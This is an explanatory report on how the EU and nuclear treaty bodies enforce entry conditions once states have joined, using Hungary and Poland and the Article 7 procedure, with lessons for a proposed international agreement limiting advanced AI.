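# Backsliding after accession: enforcing entry conditions once a state has joined

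## What leverage an organisation has before and after a state joins

Many international organisations set conditions for entry. A state that wants to join may have to rewrite its laws, open its facilities to inspectors or give up a weapons programme. Accession is the step by which it becomes a member of the organisation or a party to the treaty. A member backslides when it no longer meets conditions that it met, or promised to meet, in order to join. By then the organisation can no longer refuse entry and must use other instruments, such as suspending the member's rights, withholding money, fining it through a court or reporting it to the UN Security Council. The European Union and the nuclear treaties have both faced this problem. An international agreement to limit advanced AI would face it too, because it would only work if members complied for years after signing.

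Hungary is the best-known case. In October 2002 the European Commission concluded that Hungary and nine other candidates met the EU's political conditions for membership. EU leaders had set these conditions at Copenhagen in 1993, requiring "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights" and the protection of minorities. The check was serious. According to the Commission's *Towards the enlarged Union* (2002), officials had reported on the candidates every year since 1997 against a standard checklist, and they looked at how people could exercise their rights in practice as well as at the institutions on paper. More than 800 experts had carried out 205 peer reviews across the negotiating countries. Hungary joined on 1 May 2004.

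On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions, to ask the member governments to find "a clear risk of a serious breach" by Hungary of the EU's founding values. The concerns in the European Parliament's *Situation in Hungary* (2018) included judicial independence, corruption, academic freedom and the electoral system, and overlapped heavily with what the Commission had examined before Hungary joined. The vote opened the Article 7 procedure, which can end in suspending a member's rights, including its vote. The procedure has never gone that far against any member (Genovese, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, 2026). In November 2025 the European Parliament (2025) found that the trends in Hungary had worsened considerably since the procedure began. The procedure was still open in December 2026. Socialist members were then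 holding up an attempt to close it under a new Hungarian government, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

### The EU, the nuclear treaty and the idea of an AI agency

The EU's executive, the Commission, assesses applicants and takes members to court when they break EU law. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, decides whether to admit a state and whether to suspend a member's rights under Article 7. The directly elected Parliament must consent to each admission and can start an Article 7 procedure. The Court of Justice rules on breaches of EU law and can fine a member that does not comply.

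Unlike the EU, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a state join by its own act, without a vote by the existing parties. Apart from five recognised nuclear powers, its parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept checks, known as nuclear safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency dates from 1957, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that the treaty strengthened its role. Safeguards consist of accounting for declared nuclear material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). When the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors decides that a state has breached its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the agency, by design,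 cannot compel a state to do anything. Its most intrusive inspection rights apply only to states that volunteer for them.

An AI agency is a proposed international body that would set and verify limits on advanced AI among its member states, usually with the IAEA as the model. None exists yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a type of limit called a FLOP threshold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects common criticisms, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.

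### The external incentives model

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier gave an influential account of why candidates comply. Drawing on case studies from many policy areas and countries in Central and Eastern Europe, they concluded that what they call the external incentives model best explained when a country adopted EU rules. Governments might also adopt rules because they came to believe the rules were right, or because the rules solved a problem at home. These two explanations mattered mostly where the EU had not made entry conditional on the rules.

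The model treats entry as a bargain. Conditionality means that the EU makes a benefit depend on stated conduct, and the government accepts if it values the benefit more than what it would lose by complying. The side that needs the deal less is stronger. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) returned to the model in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* and gave the Western Balkans as an example. The EU accounted for almost 75% of the region's trade, while the region accounted for about 1% of the EU's imports. An organisation in that position can credibly say no. Membership leverage is the influence it has over a state because it can still refuse or delay that state's entry.

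Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier set all this out in words, but the core fits into two inequalities. Let M be what membership is worth to the government, and D the domestic cost of a reform, including any power the government gives up by it. Credibility has two halves, since the EU must be believable both when it promises to admit a state that complies and when it threatens to exclude one that does not. So let a be the chance of admission for a state that complies, and b the chance for a state that does not. Complying brings an expected a × M − D, and refusing brings b × M. Before entry, then, the government complies when

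(a − b) × M > D

After entry the state has M whether it complies or not, and M drops out of the comparison. What remains is the sanction it avoids. If S is the cost of that sanction and p the chance that a breach leads to it, the government keeps the reform when

p × S > D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values its control over the appointment of judges at 20 and membership at 100. To meet the entry conditions, it must give up that control. An applicant that carries out the reform has a 90% chance of admission, and one that refuses has a 10% chance. The reform therefore brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 100 = 80, which exceeds the 20 the government loses, so it reforms. Some years after entry, the reform and the government's preferences are the same, but the government now risks only a sanction, which would be a loss of 40 and which it thinks has a 10% chance of happening.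 Keeping the reform avoids an expected loss of 4 but still means giving up control worth 20, so the government takes back control of the appointments.

A harsher penalty does not help much. Even losing membership altogether, set at 100, is an expected loss of only 10 if the chance of it being imposed is one in ten. With the sanction left at 40, the chance would have to rise above 50% before the reform became the better choice. This is why Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier emphasise credibility. In LSE's *Why the EU should open accession negotiations with Albania and North Macedonia* (2019), they called the lack of credible sanctions the biggest obstacle to keeping new members in line with EU rules.

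Membership leverage can also fail before entry. If the complying applicant's chance of admission falls from 90% to 25%, the expected gain shrinks to 15 and the same reform is no longer worthwhile. Something similar seems to have happened in Turkey and in what is now North Macedonia, where early democratic progress reversed once it became clear that the EU would not reward it soon. Delay also weakens leverage, because a distant reward is worth less and easier to doubt. Finland finished the process in two years, while Turkey, as Institut Montaigne notes, applied in 1987 and is still not a member.

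The EU's leverage also weakens before accession. As negotiations advance and the EU invests in a candidate, its promise of membership becomes more believable and its threat to withhold it less so; in the notation above, b gradually rises. When the Commission endorsed the ten candidates in February 2003, it judged that they already met the political conditions, but it was only forecasting that they would meet the economic and legal ones from the beginning of 2004. It undertook to monitor their remaining commitments "until accession", in the words of the European Parliament's *Republic of Hungary* (2003). Candidates know the timetable too. BiEPAG (2026), a group of policy researchers working on the Balkans, warns that a sequence of reforms without consequences encourages strategic compliance rather than real institutional change.

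The model has gaps, some of which its makers concede. It is meant to explain only whether outside pressure is likely to bring a rule-breaking member back into compliance, not why the member started breaking the rules. It also fits some of the evidence badly. *After conditionality* reports that nearly all the new members outperformed nearly all the old ones on ordinary EU law in their first four years, whereas the second inequality would predict a decline. A narrow reading of S also leaves out reputation, which may be most of the leverage in an AI agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works from the pessimistic assumption that the signatories cannot halt each other's AI development, and reasons that the great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. That argument relies heavily on reputation, which nobody knows how to measure.

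### How the veto changes sides at entry

The value of p in the example is low because of the number of governments that have to agree. Article 49 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires the Council to act unanimously on an application, and every member state must then ratify the accession treaty. The Council also decides by unanimity each time it provisionally closes a chapter of the negotiations (European Parliament, *The Enlargement of the Union*). A single member state can therefore stop an applicant at many points. Greece blocked the start of Macedonia's negotiations from 2009 because of a dispute over the country's name. By 2017, vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, had helped to freeze around half of Turkey's negotiating chapters.

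The EU can impose its most severe sanction on a member only if every other member agrees that a serious and persistent breach exists, so one friendly government can protect the accused state. Deadlock, which would keep an applicant out, therefore lets an existing member stay in with all its rights.

Some more invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that 27 governments decide independently, and each has only a 10% chance of refusing an applicant that has not met the conditions. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. Now suppose that the applicant has joined as the 28th member, and its conduct has alarmed the other 27 governments so much that each is 90% likely to vote for a finding against it. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. Real governments do not decide independently. They bargain, and pressure on a lone holdout would raise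 the second figure. Two governments that both fear sanctions can also promise to protect each other, which would reduce that figure to zero.

Before a state joins, the existing members' veto strengthens the threat of exclusion but weakens the promise of admission. Greece's objection had little to do with the formal conditions for membership, and a state that expects a veto whatever it does has less reason to reform.

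After joining, a state can vote on who joins next and on other members' Article 7 cases, though not on its own. Hungary needed every existing member's approval to join, and later blocked Ukraine's accession talks until June 2026 (UNN, *Magyar and Metsola discussed the possible cancellation*).

Some instruments avoid this problem. The Commission can take a member to the Court of Justice without the other governments' approval, and the Court can impose fines. According to the model, compliance should therefore be stronger for ordinary EU law than for democratic standards. The nuclear regime has no equivalent. The IAEA's Board reports its findings to the Security Council, where five states hold permanent vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes how those states can shield themselves or their allies from sanctions. Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the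 first members of their proposed agreement's governing council, so the two states with the most to restrain would also judge each other's compliance.

### Breach, erosion and withdrawal

The likelihood of a sanction also depends on how a member stops complying. In an open breach, the member violates a rule that others can point to. Romania's government did this when it defied the rule of law to impeach the country's president, and it generally gave way when the presidents of the Commission and the Council told it to stop. Giving way did the government little political harm (D was small) because the president was deeply unpopular and unlikely to win the next election anyway.

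Erosion is slower and stays largely within the letter of the rules. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard the concentration of power in Hungary after 2010 and in Poland after 2015 as a clear breach of liberal democratic norms, but note that large parliamentary majorities let both governments proceed without blatantly breaking the law. A government can defend each new statute individually, and the country does not stop qualifying for membership on any particular day. The other members therefore find it harder to agree, and p falls. D is also high, because a government that relies on such changes to stay in office risks losing power if it undoes them. The EU had most influence over Hungary where a measure also infringed a specific EU law, as when Hungary forced judges to retire early. Even then, the judges received compensation but did not get their posts back.

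Legally, a state that withdraws ends its obligations instead of violating them. The NPT allows a party to leave if it discloses the extraordinary events that led it to do so. Whether a state has withdrawn or is in violation can still be disputed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but by Finke's account the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate.

The possibility of leaving also limits S. A member facing a certain and lasting penalty can stay and keep M − S, or it can leave, losing M and suffering some further harm, L. It leaves when S is greater than M + L. If membership is worth 100, as before, and L is 10, the member leaves when the penalty is above 110. A state that gains little from an agreement, and would suffer little further harm by leaving, will accept only a light penalty.

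## Whether members' compliance fell after they joined the EU

If only the prospect of membership had kept reforms in place, the eight post-communist states that joined the EU in May 2004 should have started to drop them soon afterwards. Researchers have looked for such backsliding since about 2007, and their findings depend a good deal on what they measured.

### Reform slowed in the first years

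Levitz and Pop-Eleches ran the first systematic test in *Why No Backsliding?* (2010). They tracked eight scores for democracy and quality of government in all 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007. The scores came from the World Bank and Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political freedom. They compared states that had a credible prospect of membership with states that had none, such as Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

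The new members did slightly worse, on simple averages, after they joined the EU. The World Bank scores below run from about −2.5 to +2.5, where higher is better.

| Average change per year | Before candidacy | As candidates | After accession, 2004–07 | Non-candidates, 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of corruption | +0.056 | +0.021 | −0.020 | +0.013 |
| Government effectiveness | +0.086 | +0.036 | −0.008 | +0.011 |
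| Rule of law | +0.038 | +0.008 | −0.002 | +0.015 |
| Political stability | +0.046 | +0.048 | −0.045 | +0.056 |

Only the fall in political stability was sizeable. Levitz and Pop-Eleches then adjusted for each country's history (religion, experience of statehood and pre-war membership of the Soviet Union) and for the level it had already reached. After that adjustment, the new members still did better than their neighbours on corruption, government effectiveness and elections, though mostly by less than they had as candidates, a pattern Levitz and Pop-Eleches called "coasting along". On corruption, the advantage shrank from 0.122 to 0.086 points a year.

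Because of the adjustment, the model predicts slower improvement for countries with good scores. Each extra point on the corruption scale lowers the expected yearly change by about a quarter of a point. A new member's score could therefore fall and still be better than predicted. Levitz and Pop-Eleches themselves point out that one of the stronger results is also doubtful, because Freedom House raised the democracy score of almost every new member in the year it joined, for no apparent reason other than its joining.

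Levitz and Pop-Eleches explain the lack of a reversal by arguing that other influences replaced membership leverage. One was EU aid. When they added it to their model, the new members' advantage in government effectiveness shrank by about a third, which suggests that aid accounted for part of it. Trade with the EU was correlated with progress on democracy and corruption, but accounted for almost none of the new members' advantage. Foreign travel accounted for more, at least for corruption. Levitz and Pop-Eleches think that people who have seen better government abroad demand more at home, and a survey of 1,200 Bulgarians gave this some support. Respondents who had experience of the West, or whose family did, were less satisfied with how their government fought corruption. Emigrants also vote, and one interviewee estimated that about 80% of Poles in Britain voted against the Kaczyński twins'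 Eurosceptic coalition in 2007. All of this evidence is correlational, and people in better-run countries may travel more because they can afford to.

Entry conditions may also have changed little in the first place, leaving little to reverse. The EU chose its candidates partly because they looked promising, and once Levitz and Pop-Eleches allowed for this, the evidence that the conditions had improved government became much weaker. They limited their conclusion to the years before the 2008 financial crisis. *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) extended the figures to 2009 and found the same slowdown without a significant reversal, even in the later entrants Bulgaria and Romania.

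### Corruption got worse while minority rights held up

The political scientist Mert Kartal reached a more pessimistic conclusion using a longer run of data, which covered 27 post-communist countries from 1995 to 2012. In *Accounting for the bad apples*, Kartal (2014) found that control of corruption in the new members weakened significantly after accession. In *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe*, Kartal (2016) described substantial reversals in the vast majority of the countries that had joined.

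Compliance could fall without any dramatic decision, as it did in Hungary. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Did EU Anticorruption Conditionality Work, and When Did It Fail?* (2024), Hungary passed a broad anti-corruption law, the Glass Pockets Act, in 2003. After accession, the prime minister who had championed the law lost his post, and the body meant to carry it out shrank to a few civil servants in the justice ministry. This happened years before Viktor Orbán returned to power. Latvia did better, apparently because the EU had pressed it to create a specialised anti-corruption agency, which kept working after accession despite resistance from some politicians.

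Kartal's results and those of the earlier study conflict less than they seem to. His data run five years longer and include the financial crisis. The table above also shows the start of the decline he found. After accession, control of corruption fell by 0.020 points a year, almost exactly as fast as it had improved in the same states when they were candidates. A decline at that rate is hard to detect over three years, but it would erase the gains made during candidacy in about the time they took to achieve.

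Kartal, in *Why the EU should work with opposition parties to avoid democratic backsliding*, found no such deterioration in ethnic minority rights. Membership leverage alone cannot easily explain this difference, because the EU lost that leverage over corruption and minority rights on the same day. Kartal argues that the EU works through opposition parties. While the EU was popular, its criticism of a government helped the opposition, which then campaigned against corruption. After accession, public support for the EU fell and opposition parties lost interest. Minority rights had more dependable advocates, such as the parties of the Hungarian minorities in Romania and Slovakia, whose voters cared about the subject regardless of their views on the EU.

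### New members obeyed ordinary EU law

Most EU requirements concern areas such as product standards, the environment and working conditions, rather than corruption or democracy, and the new members complied with them well. Their good record over the first four years, mentioned in the first section, lasted. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after Conditionality*, counted the Commission's formal warnings and court referrals from 2005 to 2010 and found the same pattern. Even Poland and the Czech Republic, which lagged behind the other 2004 entrants, had better records than the older members' average.

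*Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier, 2017) compared the new members from every enlargement since 1973 with the median older member at the time. Only Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, did clearly worse, at one point with more than twice as many infringements. Like the eastern entrants, they had weak administrations and high adjustment costs, but they had not gone through the same entry conditions. Sedelmeier suggests two ways the conditions could have had a lasting effect. Candidates had to build specialised offices to turn large amounts of EU law into national law quickly, and many kept them. Years of annual grading may also have led their officials to see compliance as part of being a respectable member.

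The new members' good record might overstate their compliance, because the Commission can only pursue breaches it knows about, and a state might copy EU law into its statute book and then ignore it. Börzel and Sedelmeier found good evidence that eastern members did this in social policy, especially with workplace rules, but not that they did it generally. Compliance could also decline later, although in earlier enlargements the pattern of the first ten years mostly persisted. The evidence linking the good record to entry conditions is weaker than the evidence for the record itself. The link was statistically significant in some versions of their analysis but absent in the version that compared newcomers directly with the median older member.

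This record fits the external incentives model, which predicts better compliance with ordinary EU law than with democratic standards. Corruption falls between the two, because ministers and their friends may lose a great deal if it is fought, and there is less detailed EU law on it to sue under. Börzel and Sedelmeier likewise argue that an illiberal government can exploit the weakness of Article 7 and obey the rest of EU law to keep the benefits of membership. By their figures, Hungary's compliance was average among the eastern entrants in years when Orbán was remaking the state.

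### What Fidesz did in Hungary from 2010

Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 53% of the vote in April 2010. The electoral system turned this into two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, enough to change the constitution without opposition votes.

Fidesz started with the Constitutional Court. In 2010 it ended the system that gave all parliamentary parties an equal say in nominating the court's judges. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, Fidesz took away most of its power to review budget and tax laws. In 2011 Fidesz enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. Parliament elected the five members of a new Media Council for nine-year terms, and all five were Fidesz nominees. A Fidesz member of parliament became head of the State Audit Office for 12 years, and a former party member became chief prosecutor.

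Hungary's governing parties passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 without opposition votes. The move to the new constitution ended the term of András Baka, president of the Supreme Court and a critic of the judicial reforms, three and a half years early. A lower retirement age removed many other senior judges, and parliament elected the head of a new office that had wide control over who replaced them. Fidesz also redrew the constituencies and changed the electoral rules, and in 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with 45% of the vote. A 2013 constitutional amendment stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of later amendments, so Fidesz could write a rule the court had rejected into the constitution.

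Later steps went beyond the state's own institutions. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. In December 2023 parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office. Wahl (2026) writes in *Hungary* that the office could investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests and publish accusatory reports about them.

### What PiS did in Poland from 2015

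Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS), led by Jarosław Kaczyński, won 38% of the vote in October 2015 and 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house. President Andrzej Duda was an ally, but the party was far short of the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. It therefore often had to break rules that Fidesz could have rewritten.

The fight over the Constitutional Tribunal began at once. The outgoing parliament had elected five new judges, two of them to seats that were not yet vacant. Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five others. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five were entitled to their seats, but the ruling had no effect. In 2016 the government declined to publish several of the Tribunal's judgments. By the end of that year, a judge chosen by PiS was running the Tribunal.

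In Poland, a law of January 2016 let a minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio, and another made the justice minister chief prosecutor as well. In December 2017 parliament took over from judges the power to choose the 15 judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates all other judges. The governing party, PiS, also tried to retire a large part of the Supreme Court by lowering the retirement age from 70 to 65, but backed down after the EU Court of Justice intervened. A new disciplinary chamber could punish judges, and a law that took effect in early 2020 made it an offence for them to question the status of colleagues nominated by the new council.

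### The gap between entry and decline

Freedom House's *Nations in Transit* reports, among the sources Levitz and Pop-Eleches used, give each country a democracy score from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Each edition covers the previous year.

| Edition | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 2008 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| 2010 | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| 2012 | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| 2015 | 3.18 | 2.21 |
| 2016 | 3.29 | 2.32 |
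| 2018 | 3.71 | 2.89 |

The organisation later changed this scale. On its separate 100-point scale, where higher scores are better, Hungary fell from 76 in the 2017 edition to 65 in 2024, and Poland fell from 89 to 80.

Hungary's steep decline began in 2010, six years after accession, though it had been slipping slowly before then. Poland's began eleven years after accession. Poland's score had also worsened around the time of an earlier PiS-led government, from 2005 to 2007, but it recovered under the next government. Estonia, which joined on the same day as Hungary and Poland, had a slightly better score in 2018 than in 2005.

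The EU's loss of leverage cannot explain this pattern by itself, since it lost that leverage over all eight countries at the same time. The decline followed changes of government in 2010 and 2015. Accession seems to have allowed it by removing a penalty that would have deterred such governments, but little happened until governments that wanted to backslide took power. Even this is hard to prove. As the first section described, Turkey backslid while still a candidate, and Hungary might have done the same outside the EU if it had stopped believing it would get in.

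The rival explanation starts with domestic politics. Support for Hungary's Socialists collapsed after a recording leaked in 2006 in which their prime minister admitted lying about the economy, and the financial crisis ended their chances of recovery. A disproportional electoral system then gave Orbán's party a supermajority, which was enough to amend the constitution. Orbán had lost office in 2002 and Kaczyński's party in 2007, and both men returned intending to remove the obstacles they had faced. Kaczyński had long complained that the Constitutional Tribunal made real reform legally impossible. Control of courts and broadcasters then made their governments harder to dislodge. Poland's government lacked a supermajority, which would also explain why Poland fell less far. The EU may still have played a role. Kartal combines the two explanations, arguing that outside pressure works only when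 it is useful to an opposition party.

### How the two governments defended themselves

Fidesz and PiS both said they were doing what voters had elected them to do. Fidesz could point out that it had won four successive two-thirds majorities, from 2010 to 2022, and that the constitution it replaced was a much-amended text from 1949. PiS described the judiciary as a self-selecting caste that had never properly broken with communism, and noted that politicians help choose judges in other democracies, including Germany.

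They also argued that the EU was exceeding its powers. The EU may act only where its members have given it authority, the treaties do not authorise it to design national courts, and they require it to respect each member's national identity. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then controlled by judges PiS had chosen, ruled in October 2021 that parts of the EU treaties, as the EU Court interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution.

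The argument about powers has some force, because the organisation of courts is a national matter. The EU Court replies that national courts also apply EU law, so a member may organise them as it likes but must keep them independent. Poland and Hungary accepted this when they joined. The appeal to a mandate is weaker. PiS never won the majority needed to change the constitution. Fidesz did, but it had not campaigned on a new constitution in 2010. From 2014 it competed under electoral rules and in a media market that it had shaped, though both parties left office when they lost.

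### The elections of 2023 and 2026

Both countries voted while the EU was withholding billions of euros from them, though how much that influenced the results is uncertain.

In Poland's election of 15 October 2023, PiS came first with 35% of the vote but lost its majority. Three opposition groups under Donald Tusk won 248 seats on a turnout of 74% and took office in December. Within days the new government replaced the management of the public broadcasters, using a method that some independent lawyers also considered doubtful. It also took Poland into the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Changing the courts proved much harder, because President Duda could veto new laws or send them to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. Karol Nawrocki, who won the presidency in June 2025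 with PiS's support, inherited the same power. The main PiS laws on the judiciary were then still in force, and well over 2,000 judges owed their posts to the contested council. Removing them all would cast doubt on the judgments they had given.

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, and Viktor Orbán conceded. Turnout was 79%, the highest since the return of democracy in 1990. The majority allowed Magyar to amend the constitution, as Orbán had done. A first amendment in June limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Past terms count, so in practice it bars Orbán from returning as prime minister (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). The limit also applies to Magyar (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026).

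A much larger amendment followed on 13 July 2026. According to Wahl, it restored the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction and its right to elect its own president, and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. It also set up an authority to recover state assets, immediately ended the term of Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, and brought back an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them from 1 September. In August parliament elected András Baka to succeed Sulyok, in a vote that Fidesz boycotted. Fidesz had earlier cut short Baka's term at the Supreme Court through its own constitutional changes.

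Some of these measures, such as returning jurisdiction to the court and limiting Magyar's time in office, reduce the government's power. Others remove opponents by the method Orbán used, and a future majority could use it again. In June, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, published criteria for lawfully replacing senior officials. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reported broad public support for the reversal, along with warnings from analysts of a possible backlash.

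Hungary has also agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had always refused to do, and prosecutors have dropped charges against the organisers of Pride marches. In its rule-of-law report of July 2026 the Commission credited the government with intense reform efforts but found that high-level corruption cases still seldom led to prosecution or a final judgment. According to *Orbans Erbe lastet schwer auf Ungarns Rechtsstaat* (Verstl, 2026), the report showed that Orbán's 16 years in power were still affecting the courts and the media.

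## The Article 7 procedure and why it never reached a sanction

Hungary and Poland kept all their voting rights in the EU while their governments took control of courts and broadcasters. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend a state's rights for serious and persistent breaches of the EU's founding values, such as democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The EU has used Article 7 twice. The Commission opened a procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary nine months later, but neither got past the first stage.

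### What the treaty requires

EU governments agreed on the sanction in the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997, while they were preparing to admit the post-communist candidates. The Treaty of Nice, in force since 2003, added an earlier stage for a state that is only at risk of a serious breach. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Upholding the rule of law in the EU* explains that the treaty does not formally link the two stages, so the members could go directly to the sanction stage.

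The accused state has no vote at any stage. Article 354 of the EU's other main treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), also excludes it from the total used to calculate the fractions, which is therefore 26 in a union of 27. A third of 26 is 8.67, so it takes nine governments to make a proposal. Four fifths is 20.8, so the first finding requires 21 votes.

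Suspending rights takes a stricter qualified majority than the usual 55% of members. Article 238 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) requires 72% of the participating members, or 19 of 26, when the Council does not act on a proposal from the Commission. Those members must also represent 65% of the participating states' population.

| Stage | Who can propose it | Who decides | Votes needed |
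|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach, Article 7(1) | Nine states, the Commission or the Parliament | Council | 21 of 26 |
| Serious and persistent breach, Article 7(2) | Nine states or the Commission | European Council | All 26, though abstentions do not block |
| Suspension of rights, Article 7(3) | Not specified | Council | 19 of 26, with 65% of the population |
| Changing or lifting the suspension, Article 7(4) | Not specified | Council | The same |

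The European Council, made up of the member states' presidents and prime ministers, decides at the second stage. The vote to find that a breach exists is therefore the hardest to win. After that, 19 governments could take away the state's vote, and the same number could later restore it.

The Parliament must consent to both findings by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. The same rule applies to its own proposals, and in 2018 its proposal to act against Hungary passed only because abstentions were not counted as votes cast. The 448 votes in favour were 69% of the votes for and against, but would have been only 65% with the 48 abstentions included. Hungary sued, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the Parliament had been right to exclude them.

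The text of Article 7 also leaves much to the governments' discretion. It sets no deadlines. The Council "may" find a clear risk, so it has no duty to vote even on a valid proposal. The Parliament can start the first stage but not the second, so even if the Council had found a clear risk in Hungary, the Commission or nine governments would have had to make a new proposal before the leaders could consider a breach. A state that lost its vote would remain bound by EU law, including laws adopted without it, and Article 7 provides no way to expel it.

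### How one ally blocks unanimity

Suppose each of the 26 governments independently has a 5% chance of voting against a finding of serious and persistent breach, half the figure used in the first section. The chance that none of them votes against it is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. For the finding to have a 50% chance of passing, each government's chance of voting against it would have to fall to about 2.6%. The finding cannot pass if the accused state has even one ally that is certain to vote no.

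In January 2016, almost two years before the Commission opened the procedure against Poland, Viktor Orbán said on Hungarian radio that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland. After the Parliament's vote on Hungary in September 2018, Poland's foreign ministry announced that Poland would vote against any sanctions on Hungary. This arrangement, in which members promise to veto sanctions against each other, is mutual shielding. It needed no treaty or enforcement, because a government that broke its promise would have risked losing its own protection.

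The arrangement depended on both governments staying in office, and Poland's government lost power in December 2023. Hungary already had a likely replacement in Robert Fico, who had returned as Slovakia's prime minister that October. Zsiros reports in *No majority among EU countries to sanction Hungary over rule of law* that Fico pledged in January 2024 to block any punishment of a country for defending its sovereignty, for as long as he was prime minister. Unlike Poland, Slovakia was not facing an Article 7 procedure, but its government was about to abolish the special prosecutor's office that handled major corruption cases, and had its own reasons for wanting Article 7 to remain unused.

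In January 2024, the Parliament asked EU leaders to consider whether Hungary had committed a serious and persistent breach. Neither the Commission nor any group of nine governments made the formal proposal needed for a vote, so the leaders never voted and nobody had to use a veto.

### The proposal to judge two states together

From 2016, Kim Lane Scheppele of Princeton University and other legal scholars argued that the EU could stop Hungary and Poland from using their vetoes to protect each other by acting against both at the same time. If both were accused, they argued, neither should be able to vote on the other. Both states were under Article 7 procedures from September 2018, when the second procedure opened, until Poland's ended in May 2024.

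The main argument for this reading is that a rule should not be interpreted so that it can never work. Article 354 bars the accused state from voting so that no state judges its own case. If two accused governments have agreed to protect each other, each is in effect voting on its own case by voting on the other's.

The objection to excluding Hungary from a vote on Poland comes from the wording of Article 354, which excludes "the Member State in question", in the singular. Each finding concerns one state, so when the European Council votes on Poland, the state in question is Poland. Excluding Hungary as well would take away its vote, one of its most important rights as a member, before anyone had found it in breach. Article 7 allows a state to lose that right only after a unanimous finding and a further vote. Excluding Hungary would also be open to abuse, because nine governments could disqualify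 a likely dissenter by making a proposal against it.

A more cautious version would exclude the second state only once 21 governments had found a clear risk there, but the treaty does not attach any loss of voting rights to that finding. The textual objection seems stronger, and the accused state could have raised it in court. The Court of Justice has little power over Article 7, but it can rule on whether the EU followed the procedure if the state concerned asks it to.

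Joint treatment would also have helped less than its supporters hoped. With two states excluded, the other 25 would still have had to agree. If each had a 5% chance of objecting, all 25 would agree only about 28% of the time. Joint treatment also would not have stopped Fico from objecting, unless the EU had opened a procedure against Slovakia too.

### Why ministers never held the four-fifths vote

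Mutual shielding cannot explain why the Council did not vote on whether there was a clear risk, because a single ally cannot block that finding. The finding requires four fifths of the members, so blocking it takes six governments voting against or abstaining.

If each government has a 5% chance of objecting, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least 21 of the 26 would agree is more than 99%. That chance falls to 50% only when each government is a little over 20% likely to withhold its support. Either many governments had doubts, or they expected others to withhold support and did not want to be on the losing side.

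The ministers held hearings instead. The Council must hear the accused state before it makes a finding, but the treaty does not specify how often. Hungary's first hearing took place in September 2019, a year after the Parliament's vote, and the second that December. No more were held for 18 months, during the pandemic. The Council held its ninth hearing on Hungary in October 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *An Chomhairle Gnóthaí Ginearálta, 21 Deireadh Fómhair 2025* (2025).

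At a typical hearing, Hungary's representatives described the situation in their country, and other governments could then raise issues and ask questions. Before the May 2025 hearing, a diplomat told Zsiros that the aim was to update the Council on Hungary. Hungary had just banned the Budapest Pride march and was considering a law against foreign-funded organisations and media. Even so, the diplomat was "not sure that we at this stage have the required votes".

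The Council could have sent Hungary recommendations without finding a clear risk, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) notes that the Council never did. Although recommendations would have been a mild step, the treaty requires the same four-fifths majority for them as for a finding of clear risk.

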